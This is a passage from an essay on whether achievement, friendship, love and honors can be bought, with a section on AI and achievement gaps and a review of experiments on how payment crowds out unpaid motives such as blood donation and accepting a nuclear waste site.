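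The numbers are artificial, but it seems right that an achievement can shrink gradually. It also matters what else the buyer does. Organizing a large expedition is complicated, and an organizer who never leaves Base Camp may achieve more, as an organizer, than a client who reaches the summit. Hundreds of porters carried supplies for the 1953 expedition that made the first ascent of Everest, and Hillary and Tenzing breathed bottled oxygen. If paid help or oxygen always ruined a climb, it would have ruined this one, which is Bradford's own example of a great achievement.

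Since then, opinion about oxygen has changed. In 1978 Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed Everest without it, and many elite climbers now regard an ascent with oxygen as a lesser feat. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, mountaineering had fewer arbitrary rules at first. When getting up Everest at all was a challenge, climbers had little reason to refuse help. As the climb became easier, they kept it difficult by giving up some of the help available. In Suits's terms, they changed the rules, so two people who both say they climbed Everest may have played different games.

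People object less to training than to any other purchase. A climber can pay for coaches and months at altitude, and the strength and judgment she gains are her own. But training is a harder case for Bradford's theory than oxygen is. If difficulty is effort, good training makes the climb less difficult and therefore less of an achievement. Von Kriegstein objects that, on Bradford's account, the swimmer Michael Phelps's Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile within an hour would be for a third-grader.

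Counting the years of training as part of the process would help, since Phelps worked very hard for his ease in the water. It would also explain why buying lessons differs from buying a drug that gives the same strength overnight. The money pays for a teacher, but the student still has to learn. Even so, lessons have been considered dishonorable under some codes. Elster calls secretly taking fencing lessons before a duel "a dishonorable but useful practice." The duelist would win by his own skill, but the duel was supposed to test his honor, and he had tried to make it safer.

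The line is hard to draw because people disagree about which task the climber was supposed to do. Bradford's theory has a similar problem. Her threshold for what counts as difficult depends on the type of activity, since a board game takes less effort than a marathon. Von Kriegstein objects that the same activity belongs to many types. A guided ascent with oxygen may be a considerable achievement as a feat of endurance but hardly one as mountaineering. Money destroys a particular achievement when it replaces the part of the work that the achievement consists in.

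### Goods that trying defeats

A climber has to aim at the summit to reach it, but aiming at some other goods prevents a person from getting them. Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, calls these goods *states that are essentially by-products*, because they come about only through actions taken for some other purpose. For example, people who try hard to fall asleep stay awake, and people who try to be spontaneous fail. Elster's other examples include forgetting something, believing something and laughing, since people cannot tickle themselves.

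*States that are essentially by-products*, a chapter of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes two mistakes that people make about such states. One is to pursue such a state directly because it is desirable. The other is to assume that someone who has it arranged to get it, when its presence suggests that he did not. Elster suspects people of the first mistake when they recommend a difficult and pointless rule because following it builds character. In his view, a practice that people justify only by its effects on their character will not have even those effects.

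Some of his examples are less convincing. He says that a scholar who works mainly for a reputation is less likely to earn one, and quotes Marcel Proust's remark that a musician finds glory only by turning his back on it. But James Watson, in his memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure, *The Double Helix* (1968), is frank about how much he wanted to beat his rivals and win a Nobel Prize, and he did both. Ambition may distract a scientist from the work, but it can also keep him at it, whereas trying harder to fall asleep doesn't help.

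By-products differ from goods that payment destroys, though the two are easy to confuse because a direct approach fails for both. An insomniac cannot fall asleep by trying to, but he can buy a sleeping pill or move to a quieter street, and the sleep he gets is real. A climber can reach the summit by trying to, but not by paying someone else to climb it for him. Friendship is more like achievement than sleep, because trying to make friends can work. A lonely man may join a choir partly to make friends, and often he makes some, though he will do better if he also likes singing.

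Elster considers a general objection in the same chapter, that "technologies" such as the sleeping pill may bring about these states indirectly. His definition in *Explaining Social Behavior* leaves room for them, since it rules out only bringing the states about intentionally "by a simple decision." The classic example comes from the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, whose advice is the subject of *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*. Pascal argued that it was prudent to believe in God, but he knew that people cannot believe something just because believing it would benefit them. So he told the unbeliever to live as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed.

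Elster discusses this plan in an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and adds that it succeeds only if the believer also forgets that he decided to believe. Someone who remembers adopting a belief for its advantages has a reason to doubt it, whereas remembering that you took a sleeping pill doesn't stop it from working. An indirect route works well when the person cares only about the resulting state, but less well when he also cares where it came from.

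*Sour Grapes* also discusses attempts to produce these states in other people. Ordering someone to be spontaneous is self-defeating, and so is behavior obviously meant to impress. Unselfconscious behavior does impress people, and Elster asks whether someone could succeed by faking it. A good actor presumably could, and a rich person could hire a teacher. Indirect routes like these often cost money, so a good that no one can get by trying directly may still be easier to get for someone with large resources.

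### When AI does the work

AI can now do much of an office worker's work, as a guide can do much of a climber's. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation can leave people without it. They compare this *achievement gap*, in which no person clearly deserves credit for something good a machine does, with the better-known *responsibility gap*, in which no person clearly deserves blame for harm a machine does.

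Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that automation may make work less meaningful, but thinks the supposed achievement gaps rest on conceptual ambiguities. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the claim that gaps will appear in some jobs from the stronger claim that work overall will involve less achievement. A job can lose one achievement and gain another, as when an illustrator becomes an art director. Whether the new achievement is as good as the old one depends on how much of the difficult work is left for her.

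The hired killer and the hired climber show that blame and credit follow different rules. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) both discuss a similar asymmetry in the use of AI, and trace the idea to Porsdam Mann and colleagues. *What Makes Creation Human?* describes users as "losing on both sides" because they take full responsibility for a text but share the credit with the system. As a remedy, it defines an author as someone who can defend, revise or retract the work and bear the consequences. This is a sensible rule for deciding who must answer for a text, but it does not make the text an achievement, just as a client can answer fully for her decision to climb Everest even if she was hauled up it.

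Scientists face the same problem when they divide up credit. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that credit follow causal intellectual contribution, regardless of who wrote the final paper, and that researchers record prompts, model outputs and human interventions so that others can check who contributed what. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it developed scientific software. The agent did most of the work, measured by time, but the physicist redesigned the architecture, rejected a misguided calibration fix and identified the correct formula. No agent in the study could have made these three crucial interventions, and the paper concludes that credit should reflect how irreplaceable a contribution was rather than its size.

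This standard makes a person's credit depend on what machines can do. If a better agent could have made the same three decisions, the physicist would deserve less credit for the same thinking. Bradford's account would not reduce the credit, because the decisions would have been just as difficult for the physicist. A historian of science may well want to know who was irreplaceable, but irreplaceability is a poor test of whether a person achieved anything. Climbing Everest in 1953 was an achievement for Hillary and Tenzing, even though they were hardly the only two people who could have done it.

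The existence of a better machine also troubles people who never use it. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players ever, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired, saying that such programs had sapped his will to play. Karlan argues in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* that the technology itself gives little reason for such despair, since a fighter jet does not make the fastest human sprinter any less impressive. Kieval's *Artificial achievements* (2023) counts AlphaGo's victory as the program's own achievement, because it has the features that Bradford lists. It is less clear why that achievement would be valuable, since Bradford explains the value of achievement by the exercise of human capacities.

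Students' use of generative AI is a more ordinary case. Herzog (2026), in *The text is not the product*, writes that generative AI forces academics to rethink the assumption that their work is to produce texts and teach students to produce them. *The AI-Extended Student Mind* uses Suits's definition of a game to argue that education needs some deliberate inefficiency, which ChatGPT often removes along with the struggle. Like MacIntyre's child who cheats for candy, a student who submits a generated essay for the grade may well get it, but he has not learned to write an essay.

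Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do in a "solved world," where technology could do every practical task better than they could. Many private efforts would lose their purpose, as jobs would. People would not need to exercise, for example, if a pill could make them equally fit. He suggests that people could take up artificial purposes, such as games, whose rules forbid such shortcuts. Other purposes might survive because honoring a tradition or another person's wishes requires taking part oneself, as in a family ritual.

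Suits had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. People in his utopia can have anything they need on request and spend their time mainly on games. One of them builds houses by carpentry, though he could order them telepathically, because carpentry takes more skill. In his half of *Games and the Good*, Tasioulas replies to Hurka that the main good of games is play, not achievement. If so, people in such a world would lose less than Bradford's theory implies, since they could enjoy a game without achieving much in it. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, is less optimistic, because the meaning people find in their work is tied to the rest of their lives. A surgeon who loses her work to a machine may find it hard to become a devoted golfer instead.

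Refusing help can protect an achievement like climbing a mountain, since people can still walk up even if a helicopter has landed on the summit, but it cannot protect the good of being first. Writing in Life & Letters (2026), the philosopher Harvey Lederman recalls growing up with the idea that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well, and seeing the polar explorers as the last of their kind. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott arrived about a month later after an exhausting march. A mathematician who insists on working without AI may be in Scott's position, having written a proof entirely on her own for a theorem that a machine has already proved.

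## The case that these goods can be bought, or that paying does no harm

In *Markets without Limits* (2015), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski of Georgetown University's business school reply to Sandel, Anderson, Walzer and other critics of markets. They give the book's thesis in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*: "anything you may permissibly do for free, you may permissibly do for money." If they are right, a neighbor who may keep a lonely man company for free may also charge him for it. Their thesis may not answer whether the man then has a friend.

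### For free and for money

The thesis allows less than the book's title suggests. Nobody may sell slaves, child pornography or nuclear weapons, but Brennan and Jaworski say this is because nobody may have them at all. Giving someone a slave is also wrong, so the price is not what makes the sale wrong. They also accept some limits that they call incidental in *If You Can Reply for Money, You Can Reply for Free* (2017). Someone who has promised to give away a guitar can't sell it without breaking the promise, but guitars in general are still fine to sell.

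Brennan and Jaworski think most other objections are about how people sell a thing, not what they sell. Anderson objects to commercial surrogacy partly because brokers behave badly and some contracts may leave the surrogate heartbroken. On Cato Unbound, Brennan and Jaworski reply that the parties could do without a broker and write a better contract. They challenge critics to find something that people may have, use or exchange for free but not for money, and then to show that no design of the market would remove the objection. In *If you can do it for free, there's some way to do it for money* (2020), they add that the permissible design must be "realistic and plausible."

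Friendship meets only part of this test. Redesigning the market doesn't help, since company sold at auction, at a fixed price or by licensed professionals is still company for pay. But a counterexample to the thesis must also be something that people may not sell, and hiring a companion is usually permissible, even though the client doesn't get a friend. Friendship is therefore not a counterexample, but the thesis is still no reason to think that friendship can be bought.

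Von Platz's *Person to Person* quotes a shorter version from the book: "If you can have it, you can buy it." Since the book is about what is permissible, "can" has to mean "may." The sentence would be false as a claim about what is possible, because a person can win a marathon but can't buy the win.

### Cash under the pillow

Brennan and Jaworski's discussion of the *semiotic objection*, the claim that a sale is wrong because of the attitude it expresses, is more relevant to love and friendship. Some critics say that a kidney market would treat the human body as a piece of meat even if it exploited no one. Brennan and Jaworski answer that the meaning of a payment is a convention, and that a society should change a convention that does enough harm. When they wrote, about 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney and most would never get one, so in their view Americans were letting people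 die for the sake of a symbol.

*The Meaning of Money*, an excerpt from the book published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, contains most of their evidence that the meaning is a convention. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, a husband should give his wife cash after sex, and it is disrespectful not to. According to the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, Americans between the 1870s and the 1930s gave money as a dignified and affectionate present at weddings and christenings. Some Romanian and Chinese families hire mourners for funerals. The anthropologists Maurice Bloch and Jonathan Parry suggest that Westerners find gifts of money awkward because they think of the economy as a separate place where ordinary morality doesn't apply. People who don't think of it that way can use money to strengthen kinship and friendship.

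The excerpt also describes an American couple, the computer scientists Bethany Soule and Daniel Reeves, who pay each other for things that most couples argue about. One of them might earn $40 for doing the dishes. Brennan and Jaworski think prices can help a couple be honest about how much something bothers them. A wife who won't pay even five dollars to stop one of her husband's habits may realize that she doesn't mind it much.

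These cases are a good answer to anyone who thinks that money always expresses disrespect. The philosopher Daniel Layman objects that many critics think some sales embody a wrong stance toward the good, whatever the sale symbolizes locally. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Some Commentary on the Semiotics of Markets* (2016), Brennan replies that Layman has not shown a difference between embodying a stance and expressing one. There seems to be a difference, because a husband who thinks of his wife as a servant he pays by the night has a bad attitude even where leaving the cash is good manners. But other husbands can follow the same custom without sharing his attitude, so Layman's distinction doesn't support a general objection to paying.

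The cases are much weaker evidence that love or friendship can be bought, because nobody in them is paying for affection. The Merina distinguish a wife from a prostitute by whether the relationship is loving and serious, so they too recognize something that cash alone does not provide. The twenty dollars an American bride received from her uncle was a present, and Soule and Reeves pay for clean dishes. Hired mourners may honor a dead man, but his widow cannot count them among the people who will miss him.

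Brennan and Jaworski also retell a story in which King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, whether they would eat their fathers' bodies, and asked the Callatians, who ate theirs, whether they would burn them. Both groups were horrified. Brennan and Jaworski conclude that the two peoples agreed about the duty to respect the dead and differed only in how they showed it. In Herodotus, the Greek historian who recorded the story, Darius asks how much money they would take to do it, and the Greeks say no sum would be enough. Convention settles how a son shows respect, but a Callatian who ate his father's body only because Darius paid him would not be showing respect, even by Callatian standards.

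Convention matters more for goods that are partly signals, such as Sandel's wedding toast. Brennan and Jaworski imagine a "Twin America" where best men spend lavishly on famous speechwriters, and where writing your own toast looks cheap and uncaring. A bought toast would express friendship there through its cost, as an expensive engagement ring expresses love here. So a society can change which purchases count as signs of friendship. But even in Twin America, a best man who secretly disliked the groom could buy a magnificent toast without being his friend.

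### Three articles named after songs

In *Can't Buy Me Love*, Sparks (2017) accepts that people can have almost any attitude to the things they buy. Many people love dogs they paid for. But he thinks that buying something expresses a preference for it over the alternatives, regardless of convention.

Sparks then argues that some of those alternatives are not for sale. An attitude counts as love, admiration, respect or gratitude only if it responds to certain kinds of reasons. To admire someone is to respond to qualities you find admirable, so you can't admire a man just because he gave you cash. You can admire his generosity, but if you "admire" him to keep your side of a bargain, you are not responding to his generosity. Sparks therefore dislikes Sandel's word "corrupt," which suggests that a sale damages real admiration, when the buyer actually gets a different good. The word also implies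 that the freely given good is better, which still needs an argument.

One of Sparks's examples comes from Brennan and Jaworski themselves. They sold places in the acknowledgments of their book for as little as a dollar, and also thanked people in the usual way. Some people appeared in both lists, which Sparks takes as an admission that the two kinds of thanks are different. The buyers probably wanted to be in on a joke, and paying got them that. But paying would not have made Brennan and Jaworski grateful for a colleague's comments if she hadn't sent any.

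Sparks uses these two points to object that a person who keeps buying the substitute and never tries for the real thing shows that he prefers the substitute. Sparks imagines someone who is about to receive intimacy as a gift but offers to pay for the purchasable kind instead, and who does this regularly. Sparks thinks this person has the wrong attitude toward love, and that no convention about money causes it.

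Sparks adds several conditions, because eating a hamburger does not show that you value hamburgers more than your health. The bought good has to resemble the unbought one and interfere with it, and the unbought one has to be available without unreasonable sacrifice. A politician who buys votes might say that she cares about real approval but can't be sure of getting enough of it to win. Sparks grants that such buyers may not have a bad attitude, but he argues that a society expresses one by allowing the market.

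Votes are his strongest case, since a voter who sells her vote can no longer give it to anybody. He does not object to paying people just to turn out. Brennan and Jaworski go further and defend some payments for voting a particular way, if that is how the voter ought to vote. Ilya Somin agrees with most of their book but writes on Cato Unbound that governments could not reliably separate good bribes from bad ones. He adds that their reasoning would also seem to permit bribing jurors to reach the right verdict.

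Sparks also expects the objection that only consequences matter. On this view, a market that makes real approval harder to get is bad for that reason, and the attitude adds nothing to the complaint. He responds with the example of someone casually tossing a bowling ball out of a fourth-floor window. Even if the ball hits nobody, the thrower has shown how little he cares about the people below.

Brennan and Jaworski (2018), in *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money*, make four replies:

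- People can buy these things without having defective preferences.
- Sparks has not shown that it is morally wrong to act on such preferences.
- He misunderstands their thesis, so he has not produced a counterexample to it.
- Looking at how people actually come to give love, it is unclear that we should prefer those processes.

Sparks had already granted much of the first reply. A widower who pays for company because nobody visits him is not turning down anyone's friendship. The second reply is stronger. A man who could have friends but prefers paid flatterers is missing something, but it is hard to say whom he has wronged. His hired companions hardly endanger other people's friendships, whereas the bowling ball could have killed someone. The third reply also has some merit. If love cannot be sold at all, it is not an example of something that people may give but may not sell. Sparks needs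 another example, and votes would be a better one than company.

The fourth reply is that bought love may be just as good as love freely given. It is the most interesting reply because people fall in love for reasons like a nice voice or a desk nearby, and kind people with neither advantage may wait a long time. After a bad divorce, someone might also reasonably prefer an arrangement with clear terms. But anyone who makes this reply accepts that bought love is a different kind of love from the freely given kind.

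Sparks's rejoinder, *You Give Love a Bad Name*, appeared in the same journal in 2019. Brennan and Jaworski have the stronger argument on whether it is wrong to prefer the substitute, at least for private purchases. But none of their four replies gives a reason to think that paying someone can make her love you.

### What is being sold?

Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, thinks Brennan and Jaworski spend too much time on the meaning of markets and too little on the meaning of goods. He says it is easy to show that markets have no essential meaning, because hardly anything does. He imagines a book called *Lotteries without Limits*, in which the author argues that it is acceptable to distribute any good at random. When readers object to a lottery for sexual partners, the author replies that the meaning of lotteries is only a convention. This would not satisfy the readers,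 because their objection comes from what they think about sex.

Rondel applies this to the Merina. Brennan and Jaworski treat them as having a market in the same good that Westerners refuse to sell, but Rondel suspects that respectful sex may not be the same good in the two societies. He also thinks that Nobel Prizes sold on a market would no longer be Nobel Prizes as we know them. This is a problem for the argument that we should judge conventions by their costs and benefits because, as Anderson had pointed out, we can't call a market more efficient at supplying a good if it changes the good. For example, a market could supply prizes faster than the Nobel committees, which sometimes take decades, but it would not be supplying the same prizes.

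Rondel calls the argument about Nobel Prizes a nearly pure semiotic objection, but it is mostly an argument that the purchase fails. If the sale destroys the prize, the buyer has wasted his money, and we would need a further reason to say that he did wrong. In a passage that Rondel quotes, Elster thinks that offering to pay for love, an honor or God's grace is not so much wrong as "conceptually incoherent." This is a little too strong for some honors, since the people who bought knighthoods from Lloyd George did become knights.

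Brennan and Jaworski could reply that the meanings of goods are conventions too. A country could start calling hired companions friends and raise its children to find this normal. Rondel agrees that people could change what they mean by friendship, but asks whether they should. The change would make little difference to a lonely buyer who wants someone to care about him for his own sake, because redefining friendship wouldn't give him that.

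Rondel argues that critics of markets usually object to *pervasive* markets, which laws and institutions support, and not to *incidental* ones, such as a private deal at a garage sale. He thinks Anderson could tolerate a few private surrogacy arrangements if they prevented some great evil. He may be right about surrogacy, but the distinction doesn't help someone who wants to buy an honor, because even one private deal with the jury spoils it.

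Volberg (2015), in *What Money Could Buy*, complains that Sandel gives many examples of corruption but never explains what it is. Readers who don't share Sandel's reaction to an example have no other reason to agree with him, and nobody can use the examples to decide a new case. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan speculates that the reaction is partly disgust. He says that about half the people who fear some harm from a market still oppose it when they imagine it without that harm, often without being sure why.

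Volberg is right about Sandel's book, and his complaint is a serious problem for Sandel's claims about kidneys. For love and honors, however, Sparks supplies most of what is missing. If a good consists in an attitude, we can ask which reasons make it that attitude and whether payment would replace them. This test also works for new cases. A restaurant that pays for a five-star review doesn't get praise, because the critic would have written the same review for any restaurant that paid. If it pays a laboratory to test its kitchen for bacteria, it can still get an honest report, because the fee is the same whatever the laboratory finds. Achievements need a different test, because payment there replaces the person's own work.

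Volberg also argues that Sandel's worry about inequality shows only that the existing distribution of wealth is unjust. But even if wealth were distributed justly, two equally rich people still could not buy each other's admiration.

### Love as a long-term deal

Brennan and Jaworski leave open whether anyone can buy love. The Cato Institute review of Sandel's book comes closer to saying that people do it all the time. It accuses Sandel of assuming that every exchange is for money. It argues that occasional payments can't buy love, but a "long-term package deal" can, or can at least maintain it, because each partner gives and receives love. Yet the review also says that anyone who tries to buy love gets something "not the real thing." The two remarks are consistent only if the first is about trading love for love and the second is about buying love with money or gifts.

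Love would then be a strange currency. Money is useful because people can store it, transfer it and spend it on nearly anything, and love has none of these advantages. A man can't save up the love he gets from one woman and spend it on another, and a millionaire has no more love to offer than his driver does. So even someone who accepts the review's description should conclude that being rich does not enable a person to buy love.

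The description is also doubtful. Sparks says that even people who exchange gifts do not give "on the condition of getting." This is a little idealized, since someone who has sent a friend five birthday presents and received none may well stop. But the missing presents matter to her mainly as evidence that her friend doesn't care about her, and that there may not be much of a friendship to keep up. If she then learns that he has been in the hospital all year, she will probably forget about the presents and go to see him. A shop might give a sick customer more time to pay, but it would still require payment.

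The review's claim that nobody would go on giving without an equally good return seems false as well. Some people look after a husband or wife with advanced dementia for years, even after the patient has forgotten their name. They may get a sense of loyalty from it, or avoid feeling guilty, but if a good conscience counts as payment, then every gift is a sale. We would still need to distinguish the loyal wife from the nurse she hires for the weekends, and the obvious difference is that only the nurse is there for the pay.

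Some relationships do fit the review's description. Aristotle observed that friends who value each other for some advantage tend to part when the advantage ends. Two colleagues who trade favors and keep a rough count may have a friendship like this, and a newcomer with enough favors to offer can more or less buy his way in. Many friendships are probably partly like this. But keeping accounts doesn't make every relationship this kind, since Soule and Reeves pay each other for chores and neither has put a price on staying married.

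### Paying for introductions

The Cato Institute review mentions in passing that money can't buy love or friendship, "though a little money does help to get useful introductions." Sparks, on the other side of the debate, similarly says that the love of a particular person may not be available, but that one can usually cultivate a chance of it with some time and effort. Both sides could therefore accept the narrower claim that money can't directly buy these goods but can buy conditions in which they may arise. This claim is also compatible with Brennan and Jaworski's thesis, which is only about which sales are permissible.

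A matchmaker's client pays to have dinner with someone she would not otherwise have met. The fee goes to the matchmaker, and the man she meets owes her only good manners. If he comes to like her, it is because of what he finds in her. This holds even if the matchmaker charges only when a couple marries. But if the matchmaker promised the man half the fee on his wedding day, the client would have reason to wonder whether he proposed for the money.

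Honors work in much the same way. A university can't buy its best chemist a Nobel Prize, but it can pay for a good laboratory, two assistants and ten years without teaching. If she then makes a great discovery, the committee has a real achievement to honor. Spending money this way is much less reliable than buying something directly. Plenty of well-equipped chemists never discover anything important, and some people go on dates for years without meeting anyone they like. Being rich can even make things harder, because rich people have more trouble finding out who really likes them.

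Buying the conditions for love can be wrong even when it works. Suppose a rich man persuades his rival's employer to transfer the rival to Singapore, and pays a hostess to seat him at every dinner next to the woman both men love. She might come to love him for qualities he really has, though she would have chosen the rival if he had stayed. The rich man would have her love, but she would be right to be furious with him.

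## What experiments show about payment and motive

Critics and defenders of markets make claims about what money does to people, and experiments can test some of them. Researchers can offer payment to one group and not to another, and compare what the two groups do. They can also tell some people that a machine wrote a kind message they have just read, and see whether they value it less than people who are not told this. Such experiments cannot settle whether a hired friend is a friend. Even if every client of a companionship agency reported being delighted, Anderson could accept the finding and still say that they were delighted with something other than friendship.

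But critics of markets also make predictions. Sandel, writing for economists in 2013, notes that people might oppose a market in children because putting a price on them would erode the norm of unconditional parental love. That would be a case of *crowding out*, in which money weakens unpaid motives.

Crowding out is hard to observe because researchers see what people do and have to guess why. Paid donors might care less about the patients and still give more blood, if the money more than made up for the lost concern. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, point out that economists look for crowding out while a reward is on offer, and psychologists look for it after the reward has stopped. What people do after the reward stops is better evidence about their motives, because money is no longer making up for any lost concern.

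### Paid blood

The debate began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), by the British social researcher Richard Titmuss. He compared the United States, which depended mostly on paid blood donors, with Britain, which did not pay donors. He argued that blood from paid donors was more often infected, because people who need the money have a reason to hide an illness. He also thought it cost more, because more of it was wasted. Above all, he believed unpaid giving was morally better, and feared that payment would leave people less free to give to strangers.

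Many writers say Titmuss expected payment to reduce the amount of blood collected, but Niza and colleagues say he never predicted this. The prediction would have been hard to defend if, as Gary Becker and Richard Posner objected, the United States was collecting more blood per person at the time. *A fair exchange*, an article in favor of compensating kidney donors, repeats their objection. Titmuss's evidence about motives included a Soviet survey in which only 72 percent of donors said they would continue if the payments stopped, and only half said they would give as often. Some of those donors may have started only because of the payments, so the survey doesn't necessarily show crowding out.

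*Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2008) reports an experiment in Gothenburg, Sweden, where blood donors may not be paid. The researchers offered 262 students the health examination that new donors have to pass. One group got no money, another got 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. Without payment, 43 percent agreed to the examination, compared with 33 percent with payment and 44 percent with the charity option. In a sample this small, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

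Among women, agreement fell from 52 percent to 30 percent when they were offered money, and the charity option brought it back to 53 percent. About a third of the men agreed in every group. But Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare men and women, and the study had only about fifty women per group. When they adjusted for the women's field of study, the effect of payment was just short of statistical significance. Niza and colleagues add that larger studies have not found this sex difference.

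The charity option seemed to make a difference, although the numbers are shaky. If the money had simply weakened the women's wish to help, the option should have had no effect, because anyone who took the 50 kronor could have given it away afterwards. Mellström and Johannesson suggest that people give blood partly to show others that they are good, and that payment makes this harder to show. If so, payment mainly weakened the donation as evidence of the donor's goodness, much as selling a prize weakens it as evidence of the winner's merit.

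Evidence from real blood drives mostly points the other way. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) questioned the World Health Organization's policy of relying only on unpaid donors. It reviewed field studies from the United States, Switzerland, Italy and Argentina, most of which followed thousands of people who did not know they were in a study. According to Macis's summary on a World Bank blog, 18 of the 19 rewards, which ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, increased donations, and the blood was no less safe. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although donors in earlier surveys had named health checks among the rewards they would like most.

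Niza and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that rewards have no effect on donation. They considered only randomized studies published by the end of 2011, and pooled five of them. On average, a reward multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.63. That interval is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a large rise, so it would be safer to conclude that five studies were too few to tell. Neither review found that rewards reduce the supply of blood.

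The field studies have limits too. Economists' estimates of how much extra blood a reward brings in can be too high, because some donors only change where they give. Blattman, in *Markets in bloody everything*, points to a study of nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives in which a substantial part of the increase came from donors who had skipped a nearby drive without rewards. Most of the rewards were also gifts rather than wages. Macis suggests that donors may see a T-shirt as a token of appreciation, which could strengthen their motives. Niza and colleagues cite a survey of 467 donors in an Italian town, who said they would stop giving if they got ten euros in cash, but not if they got a voucher of the same value. That fits Brennan and Jaworski's view that the meaning of a payment is a convention, though donors' answers about hypothetical offers have been a poor guide to their behavior.

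The timing of a reward also seems to matter. Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) describes a field experiment with about 100,000 donors, some of whom received a surprise gift card after giving blood. Those who received the card were less likely to donate again. It can't have been their reason for donating, since they didn't expect it, but it may have changed how they saw the donation, from a gift to poorly paid work.

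The best evidence about lasting motives comes from Italy, where the law gives employees who donate blood a paid day off. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*, this raised yearly donations by 40 percent. Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, found that donors kept giving more often even after they stopped qualifying for the day off. If the reward had replaced their wish to help, they should have given less often than before. They may have formed a habit, but that is not the decline in unpaid giving that Titmuss feared.

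### A fine for late parents

Fining people for doing something wrong can also change their motives. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents were late to collect their children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late pickups at these centers rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 during the fine, and to nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centers without a fine, they fell from 10 to about 8.

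The title suggests that parents began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. The price was reasonable, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. But the money went to the center's owner and not to the teacher who stayed behind, so a parent who no longer felt guilty because she thought she had paid for the teacher's time was mistaken.

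Gneezy and Rustichini mainly defend another explanation, in which the parents' motives, including any concern for the teachers, need not have changed, but they learned something about the center. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could worry that a center might eventually do something drastic, such as expelling the child. On this account, parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

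The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, he complains that behavioral economists accept "sexy" results too readily. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centers with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, and the managers agreed that he could call them to check. Lateness rose again with the fine, and rose further when it ended. This time the researchers recorded each family separately, and the increase was largest in families that had often been late before.

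A replication by the same two economists is weaker evidence than an independent one. In online surveys, people asked to imagine being the parents say that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. But their answers are hypothetical, as were those of the donors who liked the idea of a free cholesterol test. The day-care result probably holds for small fines in places where the rules are vague, but nobody expects it to hold for a fine of a thousand shekels.

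### Nuclear waste and power lines

The best-known example of crowding out comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked about 300 residents whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8 percent said yes. When they asked the same residents again, this time offering a yearly payment to everyone in the village, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The offers ranged from roughly $2,200 to $6,500 a person, and higher offers did not win more acceptance than lower ones.

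Frey and Oberholzer-Gee conclude that the money crowded out the residents' sense of civic duty. On their account, many residents had been willing to accept the repository because the country had to put it somewhere, and the offer led them to consider whether the payment was high enough instead. But an offer of thousands of dollars a year may also make a repository seem more dangerous. And since the researchers first asked residents whether they would accept it without payment, some may have disliked looking as though they could be bought.

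*Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports a survey of 1,001 Nevada residents in which rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for twenty years did not significantly reduce opposition to a repository at Yucca Mountain. The rebates also did not cause a collapse in support like the one in Switzerland. Residents who thought the repository would endanger future generations had a reason to refuse that the money did not address.

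Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines*, randomly divided more than 6,500 German households into three groups, so that no one was asked twice. Each household voted in an imaginary referendum on new power lines near its home. One group was told nothing about compensation. In another, each household would get €100, €250 or €500 a year. In the third, the money would go to the community, which German law requires to spend it on nature conservation. Support was lowest among households that would get the money themselves, while money for the community made no significant difference.

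Simora and colleagues cannot say for certain that a personal payment crowded out people's goodwill, because it might have alerted them to possible harm from the power lines. The difference between personal and community payments still hints at crowding out, since people who vote for a power line that pays for a local nature reserve can still think of themselves as public-spirited. Swiss opinion seems to fit this. In a 2023 survey described in gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71 percent agreed that the region that takes the country's radioactive waste should get a reward, provided it was not excessive.

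### Paying people to get vaccinated

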